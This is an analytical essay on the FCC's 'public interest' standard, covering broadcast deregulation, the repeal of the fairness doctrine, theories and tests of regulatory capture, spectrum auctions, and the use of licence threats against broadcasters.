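The fourth step changes the meaning of the standard. Sophos (1990), in *The Public Interest, Convenience, or Necessity*, points out that in broadcasting the phrase had always meant more than what the public wants to hear. Much of the writing about it also asked what people ought to hear, on the theory that voters need information to govern themselves. Fowler and Brenner replaced that judgement with what the public wants, which a ratings company can measure. This had an obvious appeal for an agency that had failed for fifty years to define good service.

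But the first two steps do not establish the fourth. If scarcity has ended and the First Amendment protects broadcasters, the government may have no grounds for imposing duties on them, but it does not follow that whatever they broadcast serves the public interest. Someone could accept the case for deregulation and still think that the market provides too little local news.

The third step needs real competition, so the number of separate owners matters. According to Sophos, the FCC once held that if a city had 60 frequencies, 51 licensees were better than 50, because the extra one might be the channel for solving a local crisis. It also limited any one owner to seven AM, seven FM and seven television stations nationally. An agency that relies on competition has more reason to keep such limits than one that supervises programmes directly. In the mid-1980s, however, the FCC raised each limit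 to twelve.

### Radio in 1981

The FCC deregulated commercial radio early in 1981, before Fowler's speech. It eliminated the programme logs, the formal surveys of community problems, and the guidelines on non-entertainment programming and advertising time. It conceded that this would "remove the illusory comfort of a specific, quantitative guideline". But it argued that Congress had chosen an open-ended standard to give the agency flexibility, and that this included the flexibility to deregulate.

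Stations still had to offer some programmes about issues facing their communities, and a listener could still oppose a licence renewal on the ground that a station had failed to do so. But the FCC now required the challenger to show, for example, that the station carried little or no such programming, not just less than it should. The FCC also abolished the logs that would have helped challengers show this.

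The limit on advertising had the weakest justification of the four. *What's in the 'Public Interest'?*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Next TV, recounts that an FCC study found that radio stations ran fewer commercial minutes per hour, on average, than the agency's standard allowed. That is some evidence that fear of losing listeners was already limiting advertising. But some stations may have run as many commercials as the standard allowed, and the stations in the study were still subject to it.

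### Classical music at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court considered the market argument in a dispute about music. From 1970 the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the FCC might have to hold a hearing when the sale of a station threatened a distinctive format, meaning the kind of entertainment the station specialised in. The FCC did not need to hold one if few people protested, another local station offered an adequate substitute, the format had too few followers to justify a frequency, or the format could not cover its costs.

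The FCC rejected this approach in a 1976 policy statement. It said the approach would require it to classify formats, decide which were unique and weigh how strongly people felt about them. The D.C. Circuit had suggested that nineteenth- and twentieth-century classical music could count as different formats. The FCC also thought a station would be less willing to try a new format if dropping it later might mean a hearing. When a station abandoned a format, others often adjusted their own to pick up its listeners.

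The D.C. Circuit struck the policy statement down, but the Supreme Court reinstated it by seven votes to two in *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981). Justice Byron White wrote that both sides agreed the market usually produced enough variety. They disagreed about the exceptional cases, and about whether hearings would do more good than harm. White found the FCC's predictions on both points reasonable, and said Congress had given the agency the job of weighing the policies. He added that the FCC should stay alert to the consequences of its rule and change it if necessary.

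Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, accepted that the FCC could generally rely on the market but objected that it had left listeners no way to show that a particular local market had failed. In earlier cases upholding general rules, including *NBC*, the Court had stressed that the agency would consider exceptions. Marshall also found problems in the FCC's evidence. The agency said that classifying formats was impractical, yet relied on a staff study that classified them. According to the same study, stations had kept developing varied formats while the D.C. Circuit's doctrine was in force, which undercut the claim that the doctrine deterred innovation.

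Marshall had the stronger argument about evidence. A procedure for exceptions would also have tested the FCC's prediction, because the petitions would have shown where the market was leaving people out. The majority replied only that the Court had never required such a procedure.

*WNCN* is a narrower precedent than it may appear. The FCC had generally left entertainment formats to stations before 1970, so it was returning to its earlier position. The U.S. Supreme Court also expressly declined to decide whether the FCC's policies on news and other non-entertainment programming complied with the Act.

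### Television, and a reversed burden of proof

In 1984 the FCC extended most of the radio changes to commercial television and to non-commercial stations. Around the same time it eliminated a collection of policies on business practices and programming that it called "underbrush". These included its prohibitions on distorting audience ratings, promoting concerts misleadingly and broadcasting deceptive advertisements.

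The FCC's reasoning mattered more than any single item on that list. It said it could not keep such policies without a "clear and compelling showing" that the public interest demanded them. For decades stations had, at least in theory, had to show that they served the public, but the burden now fell on supporters of a rule to show that the public needed it. Neither burden appears in the statute. Because there was little good evidence that programming rules worked or that they didn't, the choice of who bore the burden did much to decide the result.

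The D.C. Circuit upheld the removal of the underbrush in 1986. It held that the FCC may rely on the market to control abuses if the agency reasonably finds that this is the best method. A year later, however, the court found that the FCC had not adequately explained its decision to drop the limits on advertising in children's television.

### What the fairness doctrine required

The fairness doctrine was the best-known duty the FCC had derived from the public interest standard. Magarian (2012), in *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*, notes that its name became shorthand for the whole effort to regulate what broadcasters said. The doctrine, which had applied in one form or another since 1949, required stations to give a reasonable share of their time to controversial issues of public importance and a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them. The Supreme Court upheld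 it in *Red Lion* in 1969. In the early 1970s the FCC called compliance with the doctrine the single most important requirement for operating in the public interest, and a condition of license renewal.

The case that ended the fairness doctrine began in the summer of 1982, when WTVH in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear plant a "sound investment". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that the station had not aired the other side. In 1984 the FCC agreed, and gave the station's owner, Meredith, twenty days to say how it would comply. Meredith replied that the doctrine was unconstitutional.

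While that request was pending, the FCC concluded in a 1985 general review that the doctrine harmed the public interest, but kept it in force, partly because Congress might already have made it compulsory. *Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* says that Quello, too, had believed the doctrine was statutory. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit held that it was not. In 1987 the court told the FCC either to answer Meredith's constitutional argument or to decide that enforcing the doctrine was contrary to the public interest. That August the FCC found the doctrine both unconstitutional and contrary to the public interest.

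### The evidence for repeal

The FCC relied heavily on two findings from its 1985 report. The first was that people had more stations to choose from. In 1984, 96 per cent of households with a television received at least five broadcast signals, up from 83 per cent in 1972, and the share receiving nine or more had risen from 21 to 64 per cent. The number of radio stations had grown by 30 per cent since 1974.

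The second finding was that the doctrine discouraged the discussion it was meant to produce. A station that aired a controversial programme might have to defend itself against a complaint, give opponents free time and worry about its licence. The easiest way to comply was to air just enough controversy to satisfy the first duty while avoiding the burdens of the second. The FCC thought this particularly hurt unorthodox opinions, since stations only had to present the views the agency considered significant.

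This account of the incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it was mostly anecdotal. The FCC counted more than sixty reported instances of stations being deterred, and the broadcasters' association had collected 45 accounts. One came from a manager in Durango, Colorado, who said the doctrine made her stations "think twice" about controversial subjects. Black Citizens for Fair Media objected that many of the association's examples showed only hostility to the doctrine or no change in behaviour, and that in some the public had ended up with more information.

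The best single piece of evidence came from supporters of the doctrine. An anti-nuclear coalition had warned stations that it would demand free time to reply if they sold advertising on the issue. More than two-thirds of the stations it contacted refused to sell any. However, the coalition had itself suggested that stations could avoid the demand by refusing the ads, and it did get free time from other stations.

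In the D.C. Circuit's *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), Judge Stephen Williams upheld the repeal of the fairness doctrine on policy grounds and avoided the constitutional question. He agreed that the evidence was anecdotal, but did not see how the FCC could have done a better study. The doctrine had applied to every station since 1949, so there were no unregulated stations to compare them with. He was "frankly uncertain" how anyone could know whether its overall effect was to reduce coverage. He upheld the repeal because the FCC had found a real deterrent effect and had made the value judgement that speech compelled by government was worth less than speech that stations chose to air.

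Williams was less forgiving of untested predictions four years later in *Bechtel*, but the predictions in that case had been easy to check. It is still uncomfortable that an agency can end a 38-year-old policy on evidence that a court admits cannot settle the question.

The D.C. Circuit split over the first duty, to cover controversial issues at all. Chief Judge Patricia Wald would have kept it. She argued that the deterrent came from the second duty, to provide opposing views, and that the FCC had not identified any harm to viewers from the duty of coverage alone. The FCC said its separate requirement to address community issues would be enough. Wald answered that a station could meet that requirement while avoiding controversial issues, perhaps for fear of upsetting advertisers. Williams also accepted the FCC's objection that officials enforcing the first duty would have to decide which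 issues were controversial and important enough. That is a real drawback, but Wald was right that the case against the second duty does not apply to the first.

The FCC said it was not abandoning the public trustee model and could still attach conditions to licences. Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the agency who had urged it to reform the fairness doctrine rather than abolish it, thought the model and the doctrine were inseparable. He reasoned that if a station is a trustee for people who cannot have a frequency, fairness to their views is part of the trust.

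The repeal also left two related rules in place. They required stations to offer a right of reply to people they had attacked and to candidates they had opposed in editorials. In June 1998 the FCC deadlocked over whether to repeal them. The *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998) complained that the legal basis for these rules had disappeared more than a decade earlier.

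### Who the customers are

Fowler and Brenner's third step treats listeners and viewers as a station's customers. But in commercial broadcasting the customers are advertisers, who pay for access to an audience, so a station has a reason to attract the people advertisers want to reach. The D.C. Circuit observed in the format cases that stations tend to serve people with large discretionary incomes, and a dissenting judge noted that the FCC had not denied it.

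Suppose a town has 100,000 radio listeners. Of these, 80,000 will listen only to pop music, and the other 20,000, mostly older people, only to big-band music. Stations with the same format share its audience equally. A fourth pop station would get 20,000 listeners, as many as a big-band station would. A fifth would get only 16,000, so if stations choose one at a time, the fifth to arrive will play big-band music. But if advertisers will pay only half as much to reach big-band listeners because most of them are older, that audience is worth the same as 10,000 pop listeners. Pop is then at least as profitable for each of the first eight stations, and the big-band listeners have to wait for the ninth.

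The example leaves out costs and mixed formats, but it shows why the number of stations matters so much to the marketplace model. More stations do help minorities, as the FCC argued, but how many it takes depends on what advertisers think each group is worth, not on how much its members would value the service, because listeners to free broadcasting cannot pay more for a favourite programme. The FCC admitted that the market reflected preferences imperfectly, and its best reply was that its own officials would do worse. That may be true of choosing music, but it is less convincing for local news, where people who never watch may benefit from better-informed neighbours.

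### Congress's response

Congress never voted for the marketplace model. The FCC could point to the flexibility of the public interest standard, but Congress objected to ending the fairness doctrine. In 1987 it passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, and President Reagan vetoed it before the FCC announced the repeal. In 1991 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on another fairness bill, which also failed to become law.

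An open-ended mandate makes this sequence possible. The agency could reverse its policy by a vote of its commissioners, but because the President agreed with the agency, Congress needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop it. A legislature that cares about a particular duty is safer writing it into the statute at the start, and it can still leave the rest of the mandate open.

Congress did succeed with children's programmes. The FCC had said in 1974 that stations should offer some programmes designed to educate children as well as entertain them, but it had not set an amount. The Children's Television Act of 1990 limited advertising during children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. It also told the FCC to consider at renewal whether a television station had served children's educational and informational needs. The advertising limits are rules that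 can be checked by timing the advertisements, but the duty to educate is another standard, and some stations tried to meet it by listing cartoons such as *The Jetsons* as educational.

In 1996 the FCC added a numerical guideline under which its staff could renew the licence of a station that broadcast an average of at least three hours a week of programmes specifically designed to educate children. A station that broadcast less had to show an equivalent effort or have its renewal referred to the commissioners. The 1973 percentage guidelines, which the FCC abandoned for television in 1984, had worked in essentially the same way.

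### What happened to programmes

Talk radio grew quickly after the repeal of the fairness doctrine in 1987, and opponents of the doctrine often cite this as proof that it had suppressed debate. In a 1997 article, the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa compared radio formats before and after the repeal. They found that news, talk and other informational formats had become much more common, and took this as evidence that the doctrine had chilled speech.

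The timing fits their explanation, but other things were changing too. FM had been growing much faster than AM and taking over its music audience, which gave AM stations a reason to try talk whatever the rules were. Satellites made it cheap to distribute a national programme to hundreds of stations. The FCC had also relaxed its other radio rules six years earlier. Comparing formats before and after 1987 cannot separate these causes, because no group of similar stations remained subject to the doctrine.

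Counting talk stations also leaves out part of the doctrine's purpose, because it measures how many stations offer discussion but not whether their listeners hear opposing views. Without the doctrine, more stations could discuss politics while each became more one-sided, which would advance the doctrine's first aim, discussion, but set back its second, exposure to opposing views. Whether the public gained would then depend on how many people listened to more than one station.

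Local public affairs programming is even harder to assess. Chamberlin's figures for 1979 came from what stations reported to the FCC. Once the FCC stopped requiring detailed logs, researchers had to assemble figures from programme listings or their own samples, and those figures may not count the same things. An apparent fall since 1979 might reflect deregulation, competition from cable or a different definition of public affairs.

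The FCC could easily have learned more by staggering deregulation across regions, as it did across media when it deregulated radio three years before television. It could have ended the guidelines first in a random selection of markets while every station continued to report its programmes. Williams quoted an earlier judge's remark that "a month of experience will be worth a year of hearings", but experience is worth that much only if the agency keeps recording what happens.

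## Finding out whether the industry has captured the standard

For decades the FCC renewed almost every broadcast licence, and in the 1980s it dropped most of the duties attached to them. Station owners had reason to like both policies. One explanation is regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. But outcomes that suit an industry are easy to find, and they do not show that the industry caused them.

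### Why an undefined standard might favour incumbents

The capture argument has four steps:

1. Because Congress never defined "public interest", the FCC can answer the same question in several ways and defend any of them.
2. Some answers are worth a lot of money. A free licence is valuable, and so is a refusal to license a competitor.
3. A few companies each gain a great deal from a favourable answer, while millions of people each lose a little.
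4. The companies pay for lawyers, lobbyists and campaign contributions, and most of the public never hears about the decision.

Suppose a ruling costs ten million households $2 a year each and gives the $20 million to four station owners. Each owner could spend almost $5 million a year to get that ruling and still profit. A household that spent an afternoon opposing it would probably lose more than $2 worth of time, even if it were certain to win.

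The best-known version of this theory is Stigler's. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler reasoned that an industry would want regulation rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. He thought private methods of deterring rivals worked far less well than the certificate of convenience and necessity, from which radio law took much of its wording. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

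Stigler attributed the public's weakness to the way elections work. Voters choose a representative on many issues at once and have little reason to study each one. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies and cannot stay in office on the votes of people who mildly dislike oil quotas or farm subsidies.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. "Capture" suggests an honest agency that an industry later corrupts, but Stigler thought the industry usually got its way from the start.

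### Whether the 1927 Act was a bargain

The economist Ronald Coase had criticised radio licensing in 1959, but for a different reason. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) reprints a passage in which he asked why the FCC should decide, rather than leaving it to prices, whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi service, a broadcasting station or a film company that wanted to keep in touch with its stars. Nearly everything is scarce, he argued, so scarcity is no reason for the government to choose the users. Nobody can grow wheat on a field while others park cars on it, so the law gives someone exclusive rights to the land. Coase wanted the government to create similar rights to frequencies and auction them.

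Coase thought Congress had made an economic mistake. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) stresses that he did not accuse broadcasters of capturing the FCC, although many of his followers did.

One of those followers, the economist Thomas Hazlett, argued in 1990 that there had been no mistake. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) sets out his case before disputing it. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station* (1926), a court ordered a newer station to keep at least 50 kilocycles away from an established one, because the first to use a frequency had acquired a right to it. Courts could have built a system of property rights on that principle, but Congress passed the Radio Act instead. Hazlett saw the Act as a bargain in which existing stations accepted public interest duties, the government kept out newcomers, and politicians gained some control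 over a medium that could decide elections.

Hazlett also thinks the vagueness was deliberate. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *The FCC's Public Interest Standard* (2025), he said that Senator Dill, in a 1938 book, described the phrase as the loosest standard the courts would accept. This is Hazlett's paraphrase, but it fits the first step of the capture argument well.

Moss and Fein accept that self-interest may have played a part, but they think Congress mainly feared that a few people would control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas told the House in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, others could start new ones, but nobody could start new stations once the frequencies had run out. Senator James Couzens accepted that owners could sell their stations, but did not want the licence to add anything to the price. The limit on foreign ownership is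 also hard to explain as a favour to incumbents, since it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations.

Moss and Fein concede that speeches about the public good may hide other motives. But they ask why politicians who only wanted discretion over valuable assets did not license every industry this way. Their account better explains why Congress treated radio differently from newspapers. It does not rule out Hazlett's, because a law that Congress passed out of fear of monopoly could still protect the stations already on the air.

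In 1927 the FRC refused to widen the broadcast band, which kept frequencies scarce. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture by incumbent stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record and, according to the summary in *Regulatory Case Studies* (2014), found that all the relevant interest groups had supported the decision, from radio manufacturers to listeners, and that the incumbents were among the least united. According to ProMarket, manufacturers worried that stations would move to wavelengths their receivers could not pick up.

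Stigler advised scholars to infer a policy's purpose from its effects. Decker and Moss object in *Capturing History* (2014) that a scholar who infers capture from the theory in this way cannot then use the case as evidence for the theory.

A criterion can also favour an industry without any lobbying. The media historian Allison Perlman makes this point about early radio in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting*. The FRC reasoned that stations selling advertising and seeking large audiences could best serve the public interest, which helped well-financed commercial stations whether or not they had asked for it.

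### Television channels in 1952

In September 1948 the FCC stopped approving new television stations while it worked out how to prevent interference. It lifted the freeze in April 1952 and published a national plan, which added seventy ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels to the twelve very-high-frequency (VHF) channels already in use. The FCC made about 2,000 channel assignments across nearly 1,300 communities.

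The plan put VHF and UHF stations in the same cities, although most television sets could not receive UHF without a converter. Few cities had more than three VHF channels, so a fourth national network had trouble finding affiliates that people could watch. DuMont, then the fourth network, had asked for more VHF channels in large cities. It had closed by the end of 1956.

The 108 stations already on the air gained most, since all of them were VHF. NBC and CBS also gained, because they had the strongest affiliates. But educators pressed the FCC too, and won 242 reserved channels for non-commercial stations. Stigler himself cited television channels as an example of outsiders limiting what an industry can get. He said the allocation did not maximise the industry's revenue, because it reflected pressure to serve smaller communities.

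That does not rule out capture by the existing stations, because their interest differed from that of the whole industry. If three stations share $12 million of advertising in a city, a fourth might raise the total to $14 million but cut each station's share from $4 million to $3.5 million. Keeping the fourth station out would then reduce the industry's total revenue but leave each of the first three with more than if it had entered.

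The public interest explanation is also strong. The Communications Act required the FCC to distribute service fairly among communities, and the FCC's first priorities were to give every part of the country some television and every community its own station. A plan with those aims would leave fewer channels for big cities, whatever NBC wanted. Moving all television to UHF would have put every station on an equal footing, but millions of sets would have needed a converter to receive it. The incumbents clearly benefited from the plan, but this does not show that they were the reason for it.

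### Cable in the 1960s and 1970s

Cable systems first brought television to towns with poor reception. They later imported signals from distant cities, which gave viewers more choice but also meant more competition for local stations. In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the hundred largest markets from importing these signals unless they showed at a hearing that doing so would serve the public interest. It relaxed the restriction in 1972 but still limited how many signals a system could import. Other rules stopped pay channels from showing many films and sports events. A court struck down the pay-cable rules in 1977, and the FCC repealed most of the remaining limits on distant signals in 1980.

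On the Technology Policy Institute podcast, Hazlett described this as the FCC protecting broadcasters' profits in the name of the public interest. He said the FCC reasoned that cable would never be more than a supplement to broadcasting and would draw money away from stations whose programmes regulation could improve.

Broadcasters gained from the restrictions and lobbied for them, as did film companies and cinema owners, for their own reasons. Cable companies lost, as did viewers in large cities who would have paid for more channels.

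The FCC had a reasonable argument, though. A local station offered free news to people who could not afford cable or lived where it did not reach. If imported programmes took away the station's audience, those people might lose their only local service. Cable companies also paid nothing for the broadcast programmes they retransmitted until Congress changed copyright law in 1976. The FCC was particularly worried about UHF stations, which were weak partly because of its own 1952 plan.

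### Testing the cable case

Carpenter and Moss set out what a claim of capture has to show. They define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, has consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone making the claim must therefore:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
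- show that the industry intended this and acted on it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A suitable account for cable might be that viewers benefit from more channels as long as people without cable keep a free local station. By that account, the restrictions served the public only if imported signals would otherwise have driven such stations off the air. The number of television stations kept growing in the 1980s, after most of the restrictions had ended, which suggests the danger was small. But stations might have been more vulnerable in 1966, when UHF was weaker.

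The second requirement is easier to meet. The FCC declined to regulate cable in 1959, but by 1966 it was restricting cable in the largest markets to protect broadcasters. Policy clearly moved towards the broadcasters' interest. Whether it also moved away from the public's interest depends on how many stations would have closed without the restrictions.

There is some direct evidence of industry influence on the pay-cable rules. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit found that companies had discussed the rules privately with the FCC while it was deciding on them. Broadcasters had about twice as many of these meetings as cable companies, and public interest groups had none. The court thought this was consistent with claims of undue industry influence but drew no firm conclusion about the meetings' effect on the rules. The meetings took place years after the FCC adopted its 1966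 restrictions, so they do little to explain that earlier decision.

The case for capture is therefore stronger for cable than for the 1952 plan, but it falls short of proof. Carpenter and Moss think the evidence on the third requirement is incomplete even for airline regulation, which they consider the closest American example.

They demand strong evidence because much of the usual evidence is weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became Attorney General, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected it to become friendlier to the railways as it grew older, and said its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". His letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, was a prediction by someone with a possible interest in the matter, and it does not show what the commission later did.

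A test for capture that requires proof of intent will miss some cases, as its proponents accept. Commissioners who mostly meet broadcasters might come to think like them without anyone planning it. This would harm the public just as much, but nobody could show intent.

An open-ended mandate gives the industry something to capture, and it also makes the first requirement especially hard to meet. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring capture against what Congress intended, as expressed in its statutes. This works if the statute names a definite goal. But the Communications Act mostly leaves the FCC to decide what the public interest is, so an observer trying to prove capture has to supply a view of the public interest and defend it.

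Even if capture is proven, the right response depends on how severe it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. They call it "weak" if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public still gains overall. They suspect that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. If they are right, finding some industry influence is usually a reason to repair an agency rather than abolish it.

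### Whether a precise statute would do better

Industries can also capture precise rules. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and therefore competed with trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. Enforcing these limits required no discretion, but they still protected the railways. Stigler found that states generally set stricter weight limits where railways carried freight over shorter distances, because trucks competed most strongly with them there.

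Detailed rules can also favour large firms because compliance is expensive. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that established companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can. He also blames the cost of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking rules for many smaller banks leaving the industry. These rules might still benefit the public on balance.

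But a precise rule makes capture easier to see. Anyone could read the Texas truck rule and notice whom it helped, and changing it would normally take another vote in the legislature. Under an open-ended standard, an industry needs only to persuade a majority of commissioners, and it can try again whenever the membership changes.

The open-ended standard has also helped people with little money. In 1952 the FCC reserved television channels for education, which no statute had done, because "public interest" was broad enough to allow it. Viewers in Jackson later used the same standard to challenge WLBT's licence. Neither the educators nor the viewers could have outbid a commercial station. A drafter who replaces the standard with precise rules might therefore shut out the public along with the lobbyists, unless the rules give the public a right to take part.

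### What auctions removed

Coase proposed removing the favour by auctioning licences. Suppose three companies want a licence that is worth $50 million to the first, $40 million to the second and $30 million to the third. If the FCC gives the licence away, each has a reason to spend millions persuading it. In an open auction, the first company wins once the price passes $40 million, and the money goes to the Treasury. Companies then have much less reason to lobby officials over who gets the licence, because officials no longer choose the winner.

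Congress first authorised lotteries, in 1981. A lottery also stops officials from choosing the winner, but it gives the value of the licence to whoever is lucky. In 1993 Congress authorised auctions for most non-broadcast licences. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* quotes a newspaper report that it did so after the Clinton administration had taken up the idea as a way to raise money. The first auction began in July 1994. Over roughly the next fifteen years, the FCC held 73 auctions and sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion.

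Congress left radio and television out of licence auctions in 1993. Hazlett attributes this partly to regulators' interest in influencing programmes and the constitutional limits on doing so openly. A regulator who cannot order a station to change its programmes has more reason to keep control of the station's licence. Congress later extended auctions to most new commercial stations, but existing stations still renew without bidding. When television went digital, Congress reserved the additional channels for existing stations, free of charge.

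Even when the FCC auctions licences, it first has to decide what each frequency is for and how many licences to offer. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, made this point on the podcast with Hazlett, saying the FCC could double the number of television licences by making each channel half as wide. Companies that would once have lobbied for a licence can instead lobby over these decisions, which the FCC still makes under the public interest standard.

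The highest bidder may also want the licence to keep someone else from having it. Suppose a town's only station earns $10 million a year, and two competing stations would earn $4 million each. A newcomer would pay up to $4 million a year for a second licence, but the existing station would pay up to $6 million to avoid competition, so it would end up with both. Moss and Fein raise a similar objection to Coase, arguing that a market can allocate frequencies in an economically efficient way and still leave political speech in too few hands. An ownership limit would prevent this, but someone has to decide how strict it should be.

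### Signs an observer can check

Outside observers can check for several signs of capture without first defining the public interest. Each sign has an innocent explanation that they need to rule out.

| What to check | What suggests capture | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Who attends meetings | Incumbents meet officials often, especially after public comments close, and other groups rarely do | Only incumbents have the technical information |
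| Who drafts | The final rule repeats an incumbent's wording, and the agency gives no independent reasons for it | The wording was the clearest on offer |
| What happens to entrants | The agency refuses or delays newcomers much more often than incumbents with similar proposals | The newcomers' applications were weaker |
| Where officials go next | Commissioners take jobs with companies they recently favoured | Few other employers need their expertise |

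How an agency treats new entrants is probably the most useful sign of capture, because Stigler expected industries to want protection from rivals more than any other favour. The number of applicants matters as well as the number admitted, since an agency can have a low refusal rate and still be closed to newcomers if they have given up applying. Truckers were still filing more than 5,000 applications a year when Stigler wrote, although the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades.

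Regulators' later jobs in the industry are weaker evidence of capture. In 2011 an FCC commissioner left for Comcast after casting a pivotal vote in a series of decisions that the industry liked. Carpenter and Moss think such a case makes capture plausible but does not prove it. Comparing her votes with those of commissioners who did not go on to work for the industry would help.

Another test is whether the agency ever makes decisions that the incumbents jointly oppose. If it sometimes does and enforces them, the incumbents' influence has limits. If it never does, the observer should look at the proposals it dropped before a vote, since an industry that gets its way early leaves few defeats or victories on the record.

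## Keeping the standard from being used against critics

Officials can also use an open-ended standard against the companies they regulate. "Public interest" can cover almost anything a station does, so an official who dislikes a programme can usually find a respectable reason to question the station's licence. Within five years of its creation, the FRC was refusing to renew licences because of what stations had broadcast, and the courts allowed it.

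### Brinkley and Shuler

John Brinkley ran the radio station KFKB in Milford, Kansas, and was famous for implanting goat glands in men who wanted their virility back. On his programme, *Medical Question Box*, he read out listeners' letters, diagnosed the writers without seeing them and recommended his own prescriptions, earning money when pharmacists sold them. The FRC refused to renew the station's licence in 1930, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931). The court held that the FRC had not censored Brinkley, because it had not inspected any programme before broadcast and had only considered his past conduct.

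Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister, used his church's Los Angeles station, KGEF, to attack Catholics, Jews, judges and city officials. He once announced that he had damaging information about an unnamed man and would reveal it unless he received a contribution, and several people sent money. In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932), a federal appeals court upheld the commission's refusal to renew the station's license. The court held that Shuler's freedom to say what he liked did not give him a right to keep using a radio frequency.

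Brinkley was endangering patients, which is a good reason to stop someone whatever his opinions. The Shuler ruling is more troubling. Criminal law could deal with his demand for money, but the court also objected that he offended religious listeners and stirred up civic discord, and almost any fierce critic of a city government stirs up discord. Both rulings also left the ban on censorship with little force, because a station that expects the agency to judge its past programmes has a reason to censor itself in advance.

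### How a threat works without a refusal

The threat of losing a licence can change what a station broadcasts even when the loss is unlikely, because the owner would lose everything. Suppose a station is worth $400 million and a satirical programme adds $3 million to its profit this year. If the owner thinks that keeping the programme raises the chance of losing the licence by one percentage point, the expected loss is $4 million, so dropping the programme is cheaper. If the penalty were instead a $500,000 fine, the expected loss would be only $5,000, and the owner would probably ignore it.

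The vagueness of the standard makes this worse. An owner can check a programme against a definite rule and keep whatever complies, but one who has to guess what "public interest" means will avoid more than the agency would have punished. If a station quietly cancels an interview, there is no agency decision to appeal, and other stations can learn to avoid the same risk without hearing from the agency.

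In September 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC, which Disney owns, took Kimmel's show off the air for several days, although the FCC had not issued any order.

### *Red Lion* and the scarcity argument

The government cannot threaten a newspaper this way, because the First Amendment does not let it license newspapers. The main authority for treating broadcasters differently is *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). In November 1964 WGCB, a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a talk in which the conservative evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. Hargis said that a newspaper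 had fired Cook for making false charges against officials, and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. The station refused Cook's request for free time to reply, so the FCC, applying the fairness doctrine, ordered it to give him the time whether or not he could pay.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, along with general rules on personal attacks and political editorials. Justice Byron White's argument went roughly like this:

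1. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, and if they all did so at once nobody would be heard. The government therefore has to license some and exclude the rest.
2. Those it excludes have as much right to free speech as those it licenses, so a licensee has no constitutional right to keep the frequency to itself.
3. The government may therefore make the licensee share the frequency and present views that represent its community.
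4. The right that matters most is that of viewers and listeners to receive a range of ideas.

In *Red Lion*, the broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversy to escape demands for reply time. Justice White thought this speculative, and said the Court could reconsider if experience proved them right. He also noted that the FCC had not forbidden a programme or stopped a station from expressing its own views, either of which would "raise more serious First Amendment issues". The case therefore supports making a station carry additional speech much more strongly than it supports punishing a station for what it has already said.

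Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, examined the politics behind Cook's complaint in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). He reported that the Democratic Party had organised a campaign to monitor right-wing radio programmes and demand time to reply. The party had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book, and one of its staff had helped him with an article about right-wing radio. Bill Ruder, a former official in the Kennedy administration, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until such programmes became too expensive to carry. Cook maintained that he had complained on his own initiative.

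Friendly's account shows how a political party could use a neutral-looking duty to raise its opponents' costs. The party needed little more than a letter to file each complaint, while a small station might have to hire a lawyer. The account does not show that the FCC decided the case wrongly, since Hargis had attacked Cook by name and Cook had an ordinary grievance.

### Whether scarcity still justifies the difference

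More people still want frequencies than can have them, at least while the government gives them away, but White's second step is weak today. In 1969 someone without a licence had few ways to reach a mass audience. Now that person can use cable, a podcast or a video site, so being refused a frequency no longer shuts them out of public debate. Coase's older objection also applies, since an auction can assign scarce frequencies without anyone judging programmes.

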